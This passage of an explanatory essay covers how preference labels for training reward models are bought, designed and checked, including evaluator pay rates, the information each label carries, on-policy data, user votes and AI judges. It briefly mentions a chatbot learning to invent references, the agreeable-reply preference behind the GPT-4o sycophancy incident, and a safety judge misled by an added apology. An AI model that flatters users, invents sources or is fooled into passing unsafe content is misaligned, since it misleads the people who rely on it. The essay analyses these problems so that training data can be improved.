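| Physicist | $170 | PYMNTS |
| Doctor in the United States | Up to $180 | Infobae |
| Psychiatry specialist at Mercor | Up to $350 | CBS News |
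| Lawyer | $400 | PYMNTS |

Advertised rates vary widely even for similar work. *The AI Training Rate Card*, the job board AITraining.jobs' own count, lists rates in law, medicine and finance on 4 December 2026 that ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. Workers may also earn less than the adverts suggest. Infobae describes a video-labelling job that was paying $21 an hour when it ended and reappeared days later under another name at $16. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* quotes a worker in Colombia who earns between 5 and 25 cents a task.

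Laboratories pay more than these wages because the recruiter takes a share. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays its contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year. Dagens PS puts Mercor's gross revenue at $2 billion a year. If both figures describe the same period, Mercor keeps roughly a quarter of what its customers pay.

At that markup, the six-week, $500,000 contract in Lambert's textbook would buy about 7,300 hours from generalists at $50 an hour, or 3,500 hours from specialists at Mercor's average rate. The generalists would produce about 88,000 labels at five minutes a comparison, while specialists who needed half an hour for each would produce about 7,000. Lambert says vendors often discount the first batches to win customers, and that some have delivered what they promised only after a customer threatened legal or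 financial action.

### One label or three

Suppose a developer can afford 5,000 labels from evaluators who are right 75% of the time. They could label 5,000 pairs once each, or a third as many pairs three times each and keep the majority answer. One way to compare the plans is to count bits of information. One bit is what a perfectly reliable answer provides when either reply is equally likely to be better. An answer with accuracy a provides:

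bits = 1 + a × log₂(a) + (1 − a) × log₂(1 − a)

| Plan | Pairs | Accuracy of the recorded answer | Total information |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label each | 5,000 | 75% | About 940 bits |
| Three labels each, majority kept | 1,667 | 84% | About 620 bits |
| Three labels each, all votes kept | 1,667 | 96% if unanimous, 75% if split | About 740 bits |

With a fixed budget, collecting one vote on each of many pairs is better than collecting three votes on each of fewer pairs, because the second and third votes on a pair partly repeat the first. Keeping only the majority answer loses further information, because it doesn't record whether the vote was unanimous or split, and a unanimous vote is much more reliable.

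Repeated labels let the developer find unreliable evaluators by comparing different people's answers on the same pairs. Suppose the 75% accuracy is an average over 20 people, of whom 15 are right 83% of the time and five click at random. The developer could find the five without collecting three labels on every pair. Everyone could judge the same 50 pairs and then 200 pairs of their own. The careful evaluators would match the majority on about 42 of the shared pairs and the others on about 25, a difference that chance would rarely hide. Dropping the five would leave about 1,100 bits of information, more than the 940 from single labels. If all 20 people were equally reliable, using shared pairs would instead reduce the total to about 800 bits.

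Collecting three labels per pair can also be better when the pairs are expensive to prepare. If preparing a pair costs slightly more than one label, the majority of three labels provides more information per dollar than a single label. For example, a specialist might spend an hour writing a realistic legal problem that takes ten minutes to judge, and collecting only one label on it would make poor use of that hour.

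The same arithmetic shows when expertise is worth paying for. At Mercor's rates, an average contractor costs 2.1 times as much as a generalist. If both work at the same speed and the generalist is right 75% of the time, the contractor has to be right about 85% of the time to be worth the price. A psychiatrist at $350 costs seven times as much as a generalist. A psychiatrist who is right 90% of the time is worth hiring only for questions that generalists get right less than about 66% of the time.

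These calculations leave out mistakes that evaluators share. When generalists all miss the same drug interaction, a specialist may be worth almost any price.

### Prompts that differ from real use

Casper and colleagues say that examples should ideally resemble those the model will receive in use, with extra weight on the ones that are difficult for the reward model. Prompts written by evaluators are unlikely to meet these criteria. Users write because they need something, and they often supply a messy document or half an explanation, whereas an evaluator who has to invent forty prompts in an afternoon will tend to choose subjects that come to mind easily and requests whose replies are quick to judge.

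Developers can partly correct a mismatch between the labelled data and real use by giving some labels more weight. Suppose programming makes up 30% of real use but only 10% of the 5,000 labelled pairs. Each programming pair would then count three times, and every other pair 0.78 times. This reduces precision, because the weighted dataset would be only about as informative as 3,460 pairs collected in the right proportions. Weighting also can't make up for kinds of prompts that evaluators never wrote. Lambert says that writing prompts has become one of the main uses of human data, since the prompts determine which topics the training covers.

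Long conversations take a lot of evaluator time to sample. If each exchange takes two minutes and comparing two replies takes five, a comparison at the twentieth turn takes 43 minutes, including the 19 exchanges before it. In that time an evaluator could compare eight pairs of opening replies. The developer could collect a preference at every turn, but the 20 labels would all come from one person discussing one subject.

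Lambert explains that when evaluators choose a reply at every turn, the conversation normally continues from the chosen one. Bad replies therefore seldom become part of the history, and the reward model gets few examples of how a chatbot should recover from its own mistakes. Real users have no other reply to choose, so they often have to continue from a bad one.

Public datasets give some sense of how long examples usually are. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) assembled 40 million comparisons from public datasets and trained reward models on 26 million of them. A limit of 16,000 tokens per example was enough for most of the data, though a long coding session can run well past that. This doesn't show how long conversations in private datasets are.

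### Why comparisons go stale

Comparisons train a reward model to judge the kinds of replies evaluators saw. Suppose an early version of a chatbot often rambles in its introductions, and evaluators reject those replies. After training, the chatbot stops rambling but starts to invent references. The old comparisons cover rambling, which has nearly disappeared, but include no examples of invented references. This is the practical reason for collecting on-policy data, meaning comparisons of replies from the current version of the chatbot.

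Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse the benefit mathematically. They measure how well the replies from one model cover those of the ideal model. If replies from the ideal model vary ten times as much in some feature, measured by variance, the coverage number C is at least 10. Poor coverage means that few comparisons involve the differences that matter. Leaving out constants, the number of comparisons needed to bring the error down to ε is:

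fixed dataset from the starting model: at least C/ε²

new comparisons after each update: about C × ln(1/ε)

Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes 100 times as much data under the first formula and twice as much under the second. Under the second formula, each update brings the model closer to the ideal, so the next batch contains more useful comparisons. But this faster rate can hold only while poor coverage is the main obstacle. Evaluators' votes also vary by chance, and halving the error from that variation eventually takes four times as many votes, whichever model wrote the replies.

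The proof assumes that every vote follows the Bradley–Terry model and that each batch is large enough. On-policy training also suits AI feedback better than human feedback, because a model can judge new replies within minutes. A contract with weekly deliveries allows about six rounds, and a developer that updates its model more often will receive labels for replies from a version it has already replaced. Kim and colleagues report that on-policy training also did better in their experiments, but they warn that training repeatedly on one AI judge can lead to overfitting.

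### Choosing the most informative pairs

Active selection means using the current reward model to decide which pairs to label next, which can make labels more informative. Suppose an evaluator is right 75% of the time. If the reward model gives each reply in a pair an even chance of being better, the evaluator's label provides 0.19 bits. If the reward model is already 95% sure which reply is better, and its confidence is justified, the label provides only 0.04 bits, about a fifth as much.

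In their 2017 work on simulated robots and games, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing clips at random.

A reward model can be uncertain because it has too little data or because people are evenly divided, and more labels help only in the first case. Zhang and colleagues found that a small gap between two rewards did not identify the pairs that divide people, which suggests that ordinary scores are a poor way to tell the two cases apart. A reward model can also be confidently wrong. If it has learned to favour invented statistics, it may score a false answer far above a true one, and a rule that selects uncertain pairs for human labelling will never select that pair.

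Liu and colleagues partly avoid this problem by looking for the reward model's errors instead of pairs it is unsure about. They test the model on pairs that people have checked. For each pair it gets wrong, they retrieve up to eight similar pairs for AI judges to label. If the model gives the right answer with probability p, they retrieve 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up, so four at 60% and one at 90%. The method can find confident mistakes, but only ones that resemble a mistake people have already caught. Their published comparisons don't show how much of the gain comes from active selection rather than other parts of the procedure.

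### Votes from users

Users' votes cost almost nothing, and they come with real prompts on subjects the users often understand better than a hired evaluator would. But a user who wants to get on with their work may click either reply. *Users as Annotators* proposes a way to estimate who is paying attention. The developer shows each user replies from two models, one known to be better on average, and counts how often the user prefers the better model:

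chance of choosing the better model = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often careful people choose the better model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If μ is 74%, a user who is attentive half the time chooses the better model 62% of the time, and a random clicker 50%. Experts can estimate μ from a few dozen comparisons. An algorithm then alternates between estimating how attentiveness varies across all users and estimating each user's attentiveness.

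The researchers tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 votes each and dropped the 20% who seemed least attentive. They then trained a model on the remaining votes and measured how often its replies beat those of the original model.

| Models being compared | μ | Win rate with all votes | With inattentive users removed | With perfect knowledge of attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unequal | 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
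| Moderately unequal | 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Identical | 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

The last pair of columns shows that attentive and careless users look the same when the models are identical. Telling them apart requires models that differ, but the need for on-policy data favours comparing two replies from the same model or close relatives. If a new version beats the previous one only 55% of the time, separating the two kinds of user takes about 23 times as many votes as when it wins 74% of the time.

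These tests used a reward model to simulate attentive users, so real votes might give worse results. Like other reliability estimates, the method would rate honest users with unusual tastes as careless, and it would rate someone who always clicks the longer reply as attentive if the better model writes longer replies. It also doesn't protect against sabotage by otherwise honest voters, or against the shared preference for agreeable replies that probably contributed to the GPT-4o incident.

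### What a model's judgments change

AI feedback can remove many random mistakes. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, trained a very small model (125 million parameters) on part of Anthropic's preference data and had it label the rest. Larger models trained on these labels did as well as or better than models trained on human labels for the same pairs, according to a separate reward model. When the small model disagreed with the human label, its choice was better nearly half the time.

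When a model learns from thousands of labels, random mistakes partly cancel out. But the model also learns any preference that most evaluators share, such as a liking for confident wrong answers, and applies it to every new pair. Tao and Li scored the results with reward models and GPT-4, which may share some of these preferences, so their study is better evidence that AI feedback removes noise than that it removes bias.

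AI judges also make mistakes. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that they favour longer replies and replies in certain positions, much as people do. They also tend to favour text from their own family of models, which is a particular problem in training because developers often use an earlier version of the same model as the judge. Superficial changes can also mislead them. In one study cited in the review, adding an apology to an unsafe prompt could make a safety judge classify it as harmless. Many of these studies tested older models, and newer judges may be harder to fool.

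AI judges also agree with each other more than people do, which can hide real differences of opinion on subjects such as hate speech.

Researchers usually validate an AI judge by showing that its scores correlate with people's. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that this correlation is weak evidence when the human scores are themselves doubtful. A judge that copies a common human error will correlate well with human scores that contain the same error. People and AI judges also often follow different scoring procedures. In one widely used dataset, people scored five summaries together for fluency on a scale from 1 to 5. Later studies compared those scores with AI judgments of single summaries or pairs, made on other scales and sometimes with a different definition of fluency or no definition.

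### Combining people and models

Liu and colleagues had people produce a small set of carefully checked labels and used AI judges to label far more pairs of responses. For each new pair, the AI judges received similar pairs that people had already labelled. The final reward model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to an early version produced no improvement, so volume alone did not explain the gain.

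In a test of one round of the procedure, filtering the data with AI judges alone raised the reward model's score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the AI judges similar pairs that humans had labelled raised the score by 0.9 points more than using AI judges alone.

| What evaluators could use | Gain over the starting reward model |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two replies | 0.4 points |
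| AI-written notes on the task and what to look for | 1.1 points |
| The notes, search engines, AI assistants and a strict checking procedure | 3.2 points |

Each group of labels came from a different subset of the data, and the subsets could differ by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain, from unaided judgment, may be due to chance. The large gain came from people who searched for facts and had a model run the code, but had to make the final decision themselves. The main comparisons did not include AI judges with the same tools, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the people and how much from the searching and testing.

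Another approach is to send people only the items on which an AI judge has low confidence. Jain and colleagues did this with their fact-checker, and the published figures imply about 30 more correct verdicts, or one for every nine sentences sent to people. The figures also imply that the fact-checker made about 236 mistakes, and that people never saw about 125 of them because its confidence on those sentences was high.

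Sending people every sentence would not have solved this, because they were less accurate overall than the fact-checker and would have overturned many correct verdicts. It would be better to have expensive evaluators check a random sample of the confident verdicts. In Jain and colleagues' data, a careful expert who checked 100 of them would find about eight errors. Correcting eight errors would not repair the dataset, but the sample is large enough to distinguish a judge that is wrong 8% of the time when confident from one that is wrong 25% of the time.
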